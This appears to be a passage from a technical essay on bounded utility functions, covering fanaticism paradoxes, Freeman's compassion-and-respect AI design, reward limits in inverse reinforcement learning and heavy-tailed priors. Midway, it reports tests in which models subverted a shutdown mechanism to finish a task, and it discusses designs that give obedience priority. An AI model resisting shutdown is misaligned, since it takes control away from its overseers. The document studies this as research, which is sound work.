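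Beckstead and Thomas describe someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket that gives 10^50,000 years with a probability below one in 10^21, and they die that night.

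Every trade looks like an improvement, but the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory has one of three unpleasant implications. On a timid theory, some trade is not worth making, however many extra years the devil offers for the small drop in probability. On a reckless theory, the last ticket is worth taking. On an intransitive theory, each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

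An expected utility maximiser with transitive preferences is timid if her utility function has an upper bound and reckless if it has none. With the function n/(n + 100), the ticket holder stops after five trades, with a 99.5 percent chance of 100,000 years. She would refuse the sixth trade even if it offered 10^80 years. Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which gives more weight to bad outcomes, also leads to recklessness unless utility is bounded.

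For one's own lifespan, refusing the sixth trade is not absurd, since 100,000 years may be close to as much as anyone could want. Refusing is harder to defend when other people's lives are at stake. Suppose a raffle gives a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 people. An improved mechanism would save 10,000, but it would malfunction one time in a hundred when triggered and save only 999. With a further change, it would save 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctioned. After 1,000 such changes, the mechanism saves 10^1003 people when it works and nobody when it malfunctions. Each change seems clearly worth making. But a timid theory can imply that no number of lives would justify the small drop in the chance of saving anyone, which means that at least one of the changes is not worth making.

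A lower bound has even stranger results. Kosonen imagines a coin toss in which heads creates many unhappy lives and tails gives one person a lollipop. If those lives already bring utility close to the lower bound, it can be worth creating vastly more of them on heads to add a second lollipop on tails. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of lower bounds, since additional years of bad life do not seem to become less bad. But an upper bound alone does not protect an agent from Yudkowsky's mugger, because the mugger threatens harm.

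One reply is to place both bounds so far out that these cases arise only at scales nobody will encounter. That helps, but moving the bounds further out also lets less likely outcomes dominate a decision.

### How much good already exists

If returns diminish towards a bound, the value of helping someone now can depend on how much good there already is. Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection. They first raised it against average utilitarianism, which implies that the value of having a child depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

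Suppose the utility of a world is n/(n + 100), where n is the number of good lives in its history, in billions. Historians are 99 percent sure that n is 10,000, but there is a 1 percent chance that the records are false and n is only 100. One project adds 10 billion good lives if the records are true. Another adds 1 billion if they are false. The first adds about 0.0000097 to expected utility and the second about 0.000025. An agent that maximizes expected utility therefore prefers the second project, although it is about a hundredth as likely to work and would add a tenth as many lives. Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar case, in which the citizens of a utopia neglect a benefit to everyone to help a few people in case a conspiracy theory about the past is true.

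There is a partial reply. Suppose the total amount of good, W, cannot be negative, and its utility is 1 − e^(−W/k), where k is a constant. This function lies between 0 and 1. If the past contributed P and an option adds x, the distance that remains to the bound is

e^(−(P + x)/k) = e^(−P/k) · e^(−x/k)

so the past multiplies the remaining distance by the same factor for every option. As long as the past is statistically independent of what the options add, it never changes their ranking. An altruist with this function can therefore ignore Egypt in most decisions. The reply doesn't cover the two projects above, whose success depends on what the past was like. It also fails if W can be negative without limit, because the function then has no lower bound.

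Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, argues that the problem is more general. He compares a safe option worth v with a long shot that yields V with probability ε, where V is greater than v/ε. The total value also includes the unknown value of whatever happened in ancient Egypt, which is independent of both options. The safe option shifts the whole distribution of possible totals up slightly, while the long shot shifts a small part of it a long way. If the uncertainty about Egypt is wide enough in both directions, the long shot is at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some. Almost everybody agrees that this makes the long shot better. If events in Egypt should not affect the ranking, the long shot must also be better without them, however small ε is, which is impossible if utility is bounded.

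An earlier form of the argument relied on the principle that adding any unaffected events preserves the ranking. Jeffrey Russell showed that this principle leads to contradictions, so Wilkinson restricts it to independent events. The restricted principle is attractive but hard to justify without undermining unbounded utility. Its natural justification is a form of dominance over infinitely many cases, which defenders of unbounded utility have to reject, so Wilkinson looks for a narrower one. But Wilkinson's earlier paper, *In defense of fanaticism* (2022), concludes that accepting long shots is highly plausible compared with the drawbacks of avoiding them.

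The same dependence appears if the universe proves larger than expected. Suppose an agent that uses n/(n + 100) believes the 100 billion good lives on Earth are the only ones. It would accept at most a 25 percent risk of losing them all for a chance to double their number. Astronomers then discover 10,000 billion good lives in distant galaxies. Losing everyone on Earth would now lower utility by about a ten-thousandth of its range, instead of half. The agent would therefore accept a 49 percent risk for the same chance to double the number of lives on Earth.

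The same commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* calls the end point of this process "utility death", a state in which an agent cares less and less about each new thing. The term is somewhat misleading, because an agent near its upper bound still prefers better outcomes to worse ones, and it makes the same choices as before if all its options shrink in value by the same factor. The discovery matters when the agent compares local stakes with remote ones, or when the curve's shape changes its attitude to risk, as in the example.

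### When everyone prefers the rejected option

Kosonen shows that a bound can also conflict with ex ante Pareto, the principle that if a prospect is at least as good for everyone and better for some people, then it is better overall.

Suppose a system serves 100 people and values their total welfare W at W/(W + 100). It can give everyone 1 unit of welfare for certain, or toss a fair coin and give everyone 3 units on heads and nothing on tails. The gamble gives each person an expected 1.5 units, so it is better for everyone if expected welfare is the right measure of what is good for them. But the system chooses the certain option, because that has a utility of 0.5 and the gamble has an expected utility of only 0.375.

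Other curves, including the logarithm, cause the same conflict. A bound makes it unavoidable if total welfare can grow without limit, because a rising straight line eventually exceeds any bound. Kosonen concludes that combining total utilitarianism with expected utility theory and bounded utilities must violate the principle.

For a fixed group of people, a designer can avoid the conflict by bounding each person's utility separately and then adding the results. If 100 functions each lie between 0 and 1, their sum lies between 0 and 100, and whatever raises everyone's expected utility also raises the expected sum. This solution fails when the number of people has no limit, because the sum then has no limit either. The objection is therefore more serious for a theory of population ethics than for a system with a fixed list of users.

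Ignoring small probabilities violates the principle too. In another of Kosonen's cases, someone fires into the air at a crowded celebration. Everybody enjoys a moment of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is small enough to ignore, so the shot counts as better for each of them, even though the bullet will very probably hit someone.

### Infinitely large differences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, also known as the Archimedean condition, requires that a small enough chance of the best option never outweighs a guaranteed middle option. This makes every difference in utility finite relative to every other. An unbounded function violates the condition if the St. Petersburg game is available, because any chance of playing is better than every finite prize. Kosonen notes that standard versions of the axioms imply bounded utilities for this reason, among others.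 The main formal alternative is to drop the condition and allow some differences to be infinitely larger than others.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes this for the shutdown problem, the problem of designing a useful AI agent that never resists being switched off. The paper cites tests in which leading 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. An expected utility maximiser will do the same whenever finishing the task has higher expected utility than obeying.

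The paper's solution has two parts. First, the person prefers that the agent shut down if she has asked it to, and that it stay on if she has told it to. Second, obeying has lexical priority over the task. The agent's utility is a list of numbers, and the agent compares two actions by the first number, using the next only to break a tie. If an action that obeys scores (1, 0) and one that disobeys scores (0, 1,000,000), the agent obeys, and it would do so however valuable the task was. With single-number utilities, a designer could make obedience worth two million, but a task worth three million would outweigh it.

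Uncertainty makes lexical priority much harder to use. Suppose the first number is the probability that the agent will obey. The agent then prefers an action that raises this probability from 1 − 10^−12 to 1 − 10^−13 over any amount of useful work, and it considers the second number only when the probabilities are exactly equal. A designer can avoid this by applying the priority to whether the action itself complies with an instruction, instead of to a probability that the agent must maximise. The priority then becomes a rule about which actions are permitted and no longer measures how good the outcomes are.

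The same difficulty arises if the infinitely large differences are in people's own utilities. Beckstead and Thomas call an agent infinity-obsessed if it prefers any chance of an infinite payoff to any guaranteed finite payoff. To persuade such an agent, a mugger would only need to claim to offer an infinite payoff, without naming a large number.

Number systems that contain infinite quantities, such as the surreal numbers, can distinguish between games that both have infinite expected utility. For example, the "Petrograd" game always pays one unit more than the St. Petersburg game. In the surreal numbers, an infinite quantity plus 1 is larger than the quantity itself, so a theory could value the Petrograd game more highly. But changing the numbers does not avoid Christiano's contradiction, because his premises concern preferences and the proof works whatever numbers represent them. A lexical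 utility function with finitely many levels avoids the contradiction if every level is bounded, because the endless series of ever better prizes then cannot exist.

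## Bounds fixed in advance by the designer

A designer can also bound a utility function before the system observes any behaviour, by restricting the function's output to a fixed range. Tim Freeman did this in *Using Compassion and Respect to Motivate an Artificial Intelligence* (2007), his design for a superhuman AI that infers what everybody wants and acts on their behalf.

Freeman's AI searches for computer programs that explain everyone's past behaviour at once. Each explanation includes guesses about what people believe and what utility they give to each situation. An explanation's prior probability comes from the speed prior, which favours programs that are short and run quickly. Freeman (2007) told the SL4 mailing list in *UCaRtMaAI paper* that utility in this design is a non-negative integer with a limited number of bits. Ten bits allow values from 0 to 1023. If a program produces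 a larger number, it overflows and the AI discards that explanation.

Wei Dai, a reader on the list, asked how this would work if somebody said "please get an apple for me." What the speaker wants depends on what she expects the AI to do, which depends on what the AI thinks she expects, and so on. Freeman replied that each explanation contains one guess about what she thinks the AI will do. Any further rounds of reflection happen inside that guess, and the preference for simple programs keeps them short. Which shop the AI goes to depends on how she and others have behaved before.

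The AI then multiplies each person's gain by their compassion coefficient and each person's loss by their respect coefficient, and adds the results. Suppose an action lowers Ann's utility by 5 and raises Ben's by 40. If both coefficients are 1, the total is +35, and the AI acts. If Ann's respect coefficient is 10, the total is 40 − 50 = −10, and the AI does not act.

Freeman guessed that the AI should weight respect about ten times as heavily as compassion. With equal weights, the AI would take money or even internal organs from one person whenever another needed them slightly more. With a very high ratio of respect to compassion, it would do almost nothing, since most actions harm somebody a little. He wanted the highest ratio at which the AI would still try to prevent most violent crime. He proposed finding it by showing the AI videos of such crimes and comparing the victims' estimated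 losses with the perpetrators' gains.

Freeman also relied on a finite time horizon, because he didn't know how to limit the AI's search without one. Discounting the future instead could leave the people the AI serves with nothing until circumstances changed. If the AI discounts utility by 10 percent a year while the economy grows by 20 percent, and the price of a unit of utility stays the same, waiting another year always looks better.

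### Does a fixed range settle the scale?

Dai's second objection was that multiplying a person's utilities by a constant changes none of her choices but changes the sum of everyone's utilities. Freeman answered that many such constants would cause an overflow, and that the arithmetic is clear once everyone's utility runs from 0 to 1023.

Many constants cause an overflow, but many others keep the utilities within ten bits. For example, if a program explains Ben's behaviour with utilities from 0 to 10, they can be multiplied by any whole number from 1 to 102 and still fit. These versions all predict the same choices, so observing Ben's choices doesn't change their relative probabilities from those in the prior.

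The prior over programs therefore sets Ben's weight in the sum, although nobody chose it for that purpose. Suppose there are only two versions, the original and the one multiplied by 100, and each extra bit of program length halves the prior probability. If the multiplication takes seven extra bits, the average multiplier is about 1.8. In a programming language where it takes only four, the average is about 6.8. Now suppose an action gives Ben his largest possible gain, 10, and causes a loss of 5 for Ann, which counts as 50 with tenfold respect. Ben's gain counts as about 18 with the smaller multiplier, so the AI doesn't act, but as about 68 with the larger one, so it does.

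The simplest explanation can also use different parts of the range for different people. Suppose the shortest program for one person outputs 1 when she gets what she wants and 0 otherwise, while the shortest program for another counts coins up to 1000. The second person's utility can then change the sum by a thousand times as much as the first's. Freeman could prevent this by requiring every function to use the whole range, but that is range normalisation, and the designer would have to defend it as a rule about how much each person should count.

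Freeman also argued more generally that an algorithm for comparing utilities exists, because people routinely make such comparisons and a computer can in principle do whatever a human mind does. Nearly everyone would agree, for example, that his desire to stay alive tomorrow is stronger than someone else's desire for dinner. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks comparison is impossible, but it is no reason to believe that a shared range of integers is the right algorithm. Agreement about life and dinner also doesn't settle how to weigh one person's utility against another's in closer cases.

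### McCluskey's criticism

Peter McCluskey (2007), in *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect*, thought Freeman's design came close to what people would need if computing power were unlimited. His main complaint was that Freeman adjusted parameters until particular cases matched current intuitions. He thought a more general method might work better in unforeseen conditions. Freeman worried, for example, about whether the AI would pay the grocer. McCluskey replied that if property rights still served people well, an AI that inferred their utility functions should discover this for itself, and that if it found something better, people would have little reason to object.

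Freeman connected his bound on utility with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven justifies belief in God. He worried that heaven and hell might make the AI's decisions about apples hard to predict. McCluskey again did not see this unpredictability as evidence of a fault. He argued that people reason badly about tiny probabilities, so when a rational AI disagrees with them about the wager, the people are more likely to be wrong.

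McCluskey has a point about beliefs, since a well-informed AI may judge the probability of heaven better than the shopper does. His argument is weaker for utilities. An AI can infer a parameter from behaviour only if behaviour carries information about it, and choices carry none about the multiplier in Ben's utility function. The multiplier has to come from outside the data, and if the designer doesn't choose it, the prior determines it. McCluskey himself found no clear explanation in the paper of how the AI would infer utility functions from behaviour.

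### The maximum reward in inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning needed a limit on rewards from the start. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) observed that many reward functions make any given behaviour optimal, including one that gives every state a reward of zero, so that all behaviour is equally good. To choose among these functions, they looked for the one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. But doubling every reward doubles the margin, so without a limit there is no widest margin. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the standard remedy of requiring that no reward exceed a maximum, Rmax. The slides also subtract a penalty, λ times the total size of the rewards, for designers who want most rewards to be zero.

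Both devices affect the inferred preferences. Suppose the shopper can see which mangoes are ripe. At one stall she picks a ripe mango over an apple, and at another an apple over a spoiled mango. Let the rewards be m for the ripe mango, a for the apple and s for the spoiled one, and ignore discounting. The total margin is

(m − a) + (a − s) = m − s

and it is widest when m is Rmax and s is −Rmax. The top and bottom of her inferred scale are the designer's own numbers, whether she cares a great deal about fruit or hardly at all. The apple drops out of the sum, so any reward between the two extremes is equally good, and the limit alone does not give a unique answer.

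Adding the penalty does give one. With λ between 0 and 1, the apple's reward becomes 0, the midpoint of the scale. A system using these rewards would swap an apple for an uncut mango as soon as the chance of ripeness passed 50 percent. The apple-lover's true threshold is 75 percent and the mango-lover's is 25, so 50 percent is wrong for both. If λ is above 1, the penalty outweighs the margin and every reward becomes zero. The formulation is still in use. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) adapts it for standard software because, unlike most later methods, it is convex, which makes its results easier to reproduce.

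In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, Rmax instead sets the range of the prior over reward functions. The simplest prior gives equal probability to every reward between −Rmax and Rmax. For designers who would rather not choose a maximum, Ramachandran and Amir suggest an improper prior, which gives equal weight to all real numbers. Its total weight is infinite, so it is not a true probability distribution, and whether it leads to a usable posterior depends on the data.

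The shopper's four visits to the half-ripe stall illustrate this. In this example, a mango there has a fixed utility of 0, β is 1, and the apple's utility has a uniform prior between −Rmax and Rmax. The table gives the posterior mean of the apple's utility after the four purchases.

| Purchases | Rmax = 10 | Rmax = 100 | Rmax = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three apples, one mango | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
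| Four apples | 5.8 | 50.9 | 500.9 |

In the first row, the single mango counts heavily against very large utilities, and the limit makes no difference. A shopper who buys only apples provides no such evidence, because a utility of 900 predicts her purchases as well as a utility of 20 does. The average is therefore about half the maximum the designer chose. With the improper prior, there is no average. This matters because Ramachandran and Amir's system acts on the average reward function.

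Ramachandran and Amir also consider priors without a hard limit. A bell curve, or the more sharply peaked Laplacian distribution, makes large rewards improbable without excluding them, and suits problems in which most states have negligible rewards. The designer then chooses the width of the curve instead of Rmax. They prove that if the observed behaviour is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm picks the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior. The penalty on large rewards in that algorithm is therefore equivalent to assuming that people are indifferent to most things.

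A third use of the limit is to speed up computation. Ramachandran and Amir prove that their sampling algorithm is efficient if Rmax shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of states. Such a small limit weakens the inference, though they say it is no real restriction because multiplying the average rewards by a constant afterwards leaves the best policy unchanged. With 1,000 states, an Rmax of 1/1,000, a discount factor of 0.9 and β = 1, the better of two actions can be worth at most 0.02 more than the other. Under the model, even an expert would then choose it at most 50.5 percent of the time, so her choices provide very little information about the rewards. Raising β by a factor of 1,000 would offset the smaller rewards, but the proof of efficiency would no longer apply.

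### Reward clipping in game-playing agents

Game-playing agents are a useful comparison because their designers know the true reward, which is the score. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) trained agents on seven video games with the same network and settings. During training, it replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, leaving zeros alone. This was meant to keep training stable, since large rewards produce large errors, which change the network too much at once. Clipping rewards this way also allowed one learning rate to work across games whose scores differ enormously. The highest scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023).

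The 2013 paper warned that its agent could not tell rewards of different sizes apart. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) gives the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost at least 100, but both count as 1 after clipping. An agent that can reach either three pellets or one 100-point ghost therefore goes for the pellets and gives up 25 points. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) notes that rewards of 1 and 1,000 are also clipped to the same value, even if they come from very different situations in the game.

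Clipping nevertheless works well on the whole. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), many Atari games happen to favour players who collect as many rewards as possible, whatever the size of each, although clipping makes some games, such as Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve. In the paper's comparison, clipping gave a significantly higher average score than the alternatives. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise says that clipping is often acceptable for learning robust behaviour, though it is not the same as maximising the original score.

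The success of clipping in Atari is weak evidence for clipping utilities inferred from human preferences. Atari researchers can train an agent on clipped rewards and then check it against the real score, which is how they discovered the problem with Bowling, but nobody has a true score for the shopper. Human preferences also lack the regularity that made clipping work in Atari, since losing a house is much worse than losing a pen.

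Better engineering can sometimes remove the need for such a limit. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* tested Pop-Art, a method that rescales the network's targets as it learns how large they are. Pop-Art kept the size of the training updates within a much narrower range without clipping, so the agent still received a larger reward for a ghost than for a pellet.

A cap on each reward is also a weaker restriction than a bound on total utility. If no reward exceeds 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the discounted total can be as high as 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Without discounting or a time limit, the total can grow without bound.

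### Limits that are too low or too high

The numerical size of a bound matters only when something else fixes the unit, such as β in the Bayesian method, the step between consecutive integers in Freeman's method, or the points in a game.

If the limit is too low, outcomes that people distinguish get nearly the same reward. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 1, the largest possible difference is 2, which corresponds to choosing the better option 88 percent of the time. If the shopper chooses A over B in 95 percent of cases and A over C in 99.9 percent, the inferred differences are both close to 2, and the preference for A over C looks hardly stronger than the preference for A over B.

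In Freeman's design, a low limit can also rule out the correct explanation. Suppose the shopper likes apples but would not accept a one in 10,000 chance of death to get one. Let death have utility 0, and let an apple add 1, the smallest possible difference. Her refusal makes sense only if being alive with an apple is worth more than 10,000, but a ten-bit utility cannot exceed 1023. The AI therefore discards the true explanation as an overflow. It might instead conclude that she doesn't care about apples or, since it also infers her beliefs, that she greatly overestimates the risk.

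Fourteen bits would be enough for her, because they allow values up to 16,383. But each extra bit doubles the most an extreme hypothesis can add to the averaged utility function. With 14 bits, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a million can add at most 0.016 to an outcome's utility, too little to outweigh an apple. With 20 bits it can add 1.05, enough to outweigh the apple, and with 64 bits it can add 18 trillion.

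For this shopper, any setting from 14 to 19 bits avoids both problems. If she would refuse a one in ten million chance of death for an apple, her function needs at least 24 bits. The same one-in-a-million hypothesis can then add almost 17 units of expected utility, so no setting can both represent her caution and prevent that hypothesis from determining which fruit she buys.

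## Extreme hypotheses about what a person wants

As Freeman feared, Heaven and Hell can make a person's decisions about buying apples hard to predict. This is partly because a purchase shows only how strongly a possible reward attracts her, which depends on both the reward's size and how likely she thinks it is.

Suppose a temple near the market sells blessed apples at a higher price. The shopper pays the higher price about half the time, so the blessing is worth about as much to her as the extra money, say 1 unit. Each row of the table explains her purchases equally well. The last column replaces her belief about the blessing with the system's belief that it has a one-in-a-million chance of working.

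| Chance she gives the blessing of working | Benefit if it works | Expected benefit, by her belief | Expected benefit, by the system's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 1 | 1,000 |

In the bottom row, she is making a version of Pascal's wager. A system that accepted this explanation would give up almost 1,000 units to get her the blessing, which is 250 times the difference between a spoiled mango and a ripe one. If it accepted the explanation in the top row, it would give up almost nothing.

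The ambiguity does no harm as long as the system uses her beliefs, because the expected benefit is then 1 in every row. But such a system would also copy her mistakes. The system may well judge the blessing's chances better than she does, as McCluskey argued, but replacing her probability with its own changes the expected benefit from 1 to either 0.00001 or 1,000.

Freeman expected the simplest explanations of a person's beliefs to dominate, but this gives little protection because a billion is not much harder to write down than 10. If the bottom row takes ten more bits to describe than the top row, it is 1,024 times less probable but still adds about 1 to the averaged benefit. A version with a trillion might take two more bits and would add 244. Freeman's limit on utility stops this growth. If utilities cannot exceed 1,023, the system's expected benefit from the blessing cannot exceed about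 0.001.

### Separating beliefs from utilities

The same ambiguity affects every choice with an uncertain outcome. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) shows that any belief that assigns every situation a nonzero probability fits the same choices if the utilities in each situation are rescaled to compensate.

*Belief identification by proxy* (2023) considers the problem of inferring from a woman's choices how likely she thinks her sick husband is to recover. Suppose she finds a dollar paid if he recovers as attractive as a dollar paid if he dies. She may think the two outcomes are equally likely. Or she may think recovery is three times as likely, but expect to need money three times as much if he dies. Economists often avoid the problem by assuming that a dollar is worth the same to her in both situations. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out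 that choices can show that such a description fits, but not that it is true.

Rawat and Rust count the unknowns in decisions that unfold over time. With ten situations and three possible actions in each, a person's behaviour provides 20 independent numbers, but her rewards, her beliefs about what each action leads to and her discount factor amount to 321 unknowns.

Economists often close this gap by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. If the system treats its own probabilities as the true ones, this assumption selects the middle row of the table. The less likely a superstition is to work, according to the system, the stronger the desire it infers from the person's behavior. If it gave the blessing a one-in-a-trillion chance of working, it would infer that the benefit was worth a trillion. The assumption can therefore produce extreme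 utilities even without an unusual prior.

The opposite approach is to assume the utilities and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred how professional tennis players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances of winning. The researchers could reasonably assign a utility of 1 to winning a game and 0 to losing it, but there is no comparable basis for assigning a utility to Heaven.

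In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) estimate a person's beliefs about how her actions affect the world. Actions that look like mistakes may be close to optimal given those beliefs. For the blessed apple, this approach favours the top row, which is also the most natural explanation. But a system that explained every unusual precaution by a false belief would be wrong about someone who carries medicine for a rare and deadly allergy.

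Gambles with known odds should help, because the person doesn't have to estimate the probabilities. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) confirms that such gambles make the utilities identifiable in principle. But in simulations that kept the total number of choices the same, including them narrowed the range of plausible utilities by less than 1 percent. Such gambles also can't be used for Heaven, because nobody can offer the shopper a known chance of it.

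### When every choice goes the same way

Choices can fail to limit a utility even when the person's beliefs are not in doubt. Suppose the shopper chooses A over B ten times out of ten, and β is 1. If the utility difference is 1, the noisy-choice formula gives this record a probability of 4 percent. If the difference is 5, the probability is 94 percent, and if it is 10, the probability is 99.95 percent. A larger difference always fits better, so there is no finite best estimate. Helzner notes that when someone always picks the best option on a menu, the estimate of how sensitive she is to utility likewise grows without limit, and only the prior can keep it finite.

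The tail of the prior then determines whether the posterior average is finite. A Cauchy distribution looks much like a bell curve near its centre, but far out its density falls only by a factor of four when the difference doubles. With a standard Cauchy prior (centred on zero, with a scale of 1) and a single observed choice of A, each tenfold range of large differences adds about 1.5 to the posterior average, so the average is infinite, as it was for the durian. Further choices of A don't make the average finite, because any large difference makes them almost certain.

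With a normal prior, the average is finite. The probability of any record of choices is at most 1, so a given record can multiply the prior density of large differences by at most a fixed factor. The tail of a normal distribution shrinks too fast for a fixed factor to make the average infinite.

Statisticians call this problem separation, and it also arises in language-model training when labels are unanimous. *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (Ghosh, Li and Mitra, 2015) gives the example of a sample in which everyone over 25 has an infection and nobody under 25 does. Age then predicts infection perfectly, and no finite weight on age fits best. Other statisticians had recommended Cauchy priors as a default for such cases because these priors pull estimates towards zero without shrinking large ones too much. Ghosh and colleagues asked whether the average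 weight exists under such a prior.

The answer depends on whether the predictor is what they call a solitary separator, meaning that it is zero or positive in every "yes" case and zero or negative in every "no" case, or the reverse. Such a predictor separates the cases without help from any other predictor or from a constant term. They prove that if the weights have independent Cauchy priors, a predictor's average weight exists if and only if the predictor is not a solitary separator.

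Suppose the shopper's utility is a weighted sum of features such as ripeness and cheapness, and each predictor is the difference in one feature between the two fruits on offer. If she has never chosen the less ripe fruit, ripeness is a solitary separator and its average weight is infinite. Now suppose she once chose a less ripe fruit that was cheaper. A huge weight on ripeness fits that choice only if the weight on cheapness is huge too. Two independent Cauchy weights are rarely both huge, so the average weight on ripeness exists, even if some combination of weights still fits all her choices perfectly. Ghosh and colleagues also consider a joint Cauchy prior under which one huge weight makes others more likely. Under that prior, none of the averages exist when the data are completely separated.

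The result can even depend on how the analyst codes the data. In one of their examples, 50 of 100 cases have a feature. All 50 are "yes" cases, and so are 25 of the 50 without it. The feature's average weight does not exist if the analyst codes the feature as 0 or 1, but it is finite if the analyst uses −0.5 and 0.5.

In practice, an average can exist and still be extreme. Ghosh and colleagues predicted cardiologists' diagnoses from 22 features of heart images, fitting the model to 80 patients and testing it on 187 others. They centred the features, so all the averages existed, but the average weight on one feature was 10.02 with Cauchy priors and 2.73 with normal priors. At those weights, the feature multiplies the odds of a diagnosis by about 22,000 and about 15, respectively.

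The error rates were similar, with 27.3 percent of predictions wrong under Cauchy priors and 25.1 percent under normal priors. Models with very different weights can therefore predict almost equally well. That may not matter much for a diagnosis, but the size of the weights affects what an AI does when it acts on an averaged utility function. A second dataset, on diabetes, had no separation, and the choice of prior made almost no difference. Ghosh and colleagues recommend normal priors as the default when there is separation.

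### One contrary choice, and the chance of a slip

Under the plain formula, a single choice of B makes the average finite. If the utility difference in favour of A is 20, the shopper picks B about twice in a billion choices, and every further unit of difference divides that chance by 2.7. This exponential decline more than offsets the slowness with which the Cauchy tail shrinks.

The result depends on assuming that people almost never slip when a great deal is at stake. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did not assume this. They trained simulated robots and game-playing agents by asking people to compare short video clips, and supposed that a person has a 10 percent chance of answering at random. Their reason was that human error does not fall to zero however large the difference is. With β at 1 and a utility difference of d,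 the formula becomes

P(A over B) = 0.9 / (1 + exp(−d)) + 0.05

and the probability of either answer never falls below 5 percent.

This small change removes the protection that contrary choices gave. Any record of n choices now has a probability of at least 0.05^n, however large the utility difference d is. The data can make a difference of a million very improbable, but they can barely lower the probability of a trillion relative to that of a million. If the prior average is infinite, multiplying the prior's tail by a tiny positive number leaves the average infinite. The posterior average therefore exists exactly when the prior average does, so with a Cauchy prior it does not exist after any finite record of choices, however mixed. Ghosh and colleagues extend their theorem to other choice formulas, provided the chance of picking the worse option falls towards zero fast enough as d grows,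 which a constant 5 percent chance does not.

Suppose the shopper chooses A 70 times out of 100. This record is about a hundred trillion times less probable under an enormous difference than under the best-fitting one, yet the average is still infinite. If she chooses A 96 times, there is again no finite best estimate, because under the model she would pick B by accident about 5 times in 100 however much she prefers A.

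Assuming random slips is still more realistic. If someone avoids a poisonous mushroom 999 times and once picks it by mistake, the plain formula gives a utility difference of only 6.9. A model with random slips correctly allows for poison being vastly worse, but it also allows for extreme hypotheses. Christiano and colleagues did not average over a Cauchy prior, and they penalised large weights in their networks, which has a similar effect to a normal prior.

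### Averages that are infinite, dominated or unstable

A computer will usually report a number for an average even when the average does not exist. Daly, Hess and Train (2012) demonstrate this in *Assuring finite moments for willingness to pay in random coefficients models* with the value of travel time, which analysts calculate by dividing the weight people put on time by the weight they put on cost. If cost weights arbitrarily close to zero are common enough, the average of this ratio is infinite.

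Daly and colleagues ran each simulation ten times, with ten million random draws per run. When the size of the cost weight was spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true average was infinite, but the runs gave a mean of about £60 an hour, with a standard deviation of £14 between runs. When the distribution thinned out steadily towards zero, the true average was finite and every run gave almost exactly £8.32. An analyst who runs the simulation only once cannot see whether the results vary between runs, and so gets no warning. Using a dollar as a local unit carries the same risk, because it means dividing by the utility of a dollar.

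An average can also be finite but depend mostly on its tail. Parsons and Myers (2016), in *Fat Tails and Truncated Bids in Contingent Valuation*, surveyed 1,382 people in New Jersey and Delaware about protecting the red knot, a migratory shorebird. Each person voted for or against a programme that would cost their household a one-time tax of between $25 and $10,000. At $10,000, 23 percent still voted yes. Nobody has infinite wealth, so the true average amount people would pay must be finite. But a cautious estimate of it rose from $102 to $2,254 when the highest tax considered rose from $200 to $10,000. The highest tax alone accounted for 69 to 91 percent of the estimate, depending on where Parsons and Myers set it.

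Cutting off the tail doesn't solve this. Ready and Hu (1995) note in *Statistical Approaches to the Fat Tail Problem for Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation* that a cut-off gives only a lower limit for the average, while a best guess has to extrapolate beyond the data and tends to be highly variable.

Average utility can jump with each observation even when utility is bounded. When the shopper bought four apples at the half-ripe stall and Rmax was 1,000, the average utility of an apple was 500.9. If she buys a mango on her fifth visit, the average falls to 1.8. An extreme hypothesis can also make the average jump upward. A one-in-a-million hypothesis that a durian has a utility of a billion initially adds 1,000 to the average. After a single observation that is 19 times as likely if the shopper craves durians, it adds about 19,000.

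### Lighter tails, medians and questions

A prior with a lighter tail guarantees a finite average, even if people sometimes answer at random. But if all the choices go the same way, the average depends mostly on the width of the prior. After four choices of A and none of B, a normal prior with a standard deviation of 100 gives an average difference of about 80, and one with a standard deviation of 1,000 gives about 800.

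A narrow prior has the opposite fault, because it nearly rules out strong preferences that people do have. With a standard deviation of 2.5, the prior probability of a difference above 25 is less than one in 10^22. That is reasonable for fruit, but the shopper who would refuse a one in ten million chance of death for an apple has a far stronger preference for staying alive. If she sometimes chooses by mistake, her choices between certain outcomes can't provide enough evidence to overcome this prior. A light-tailed prior therefore works worst for the preferences that are most important not to underestimate.

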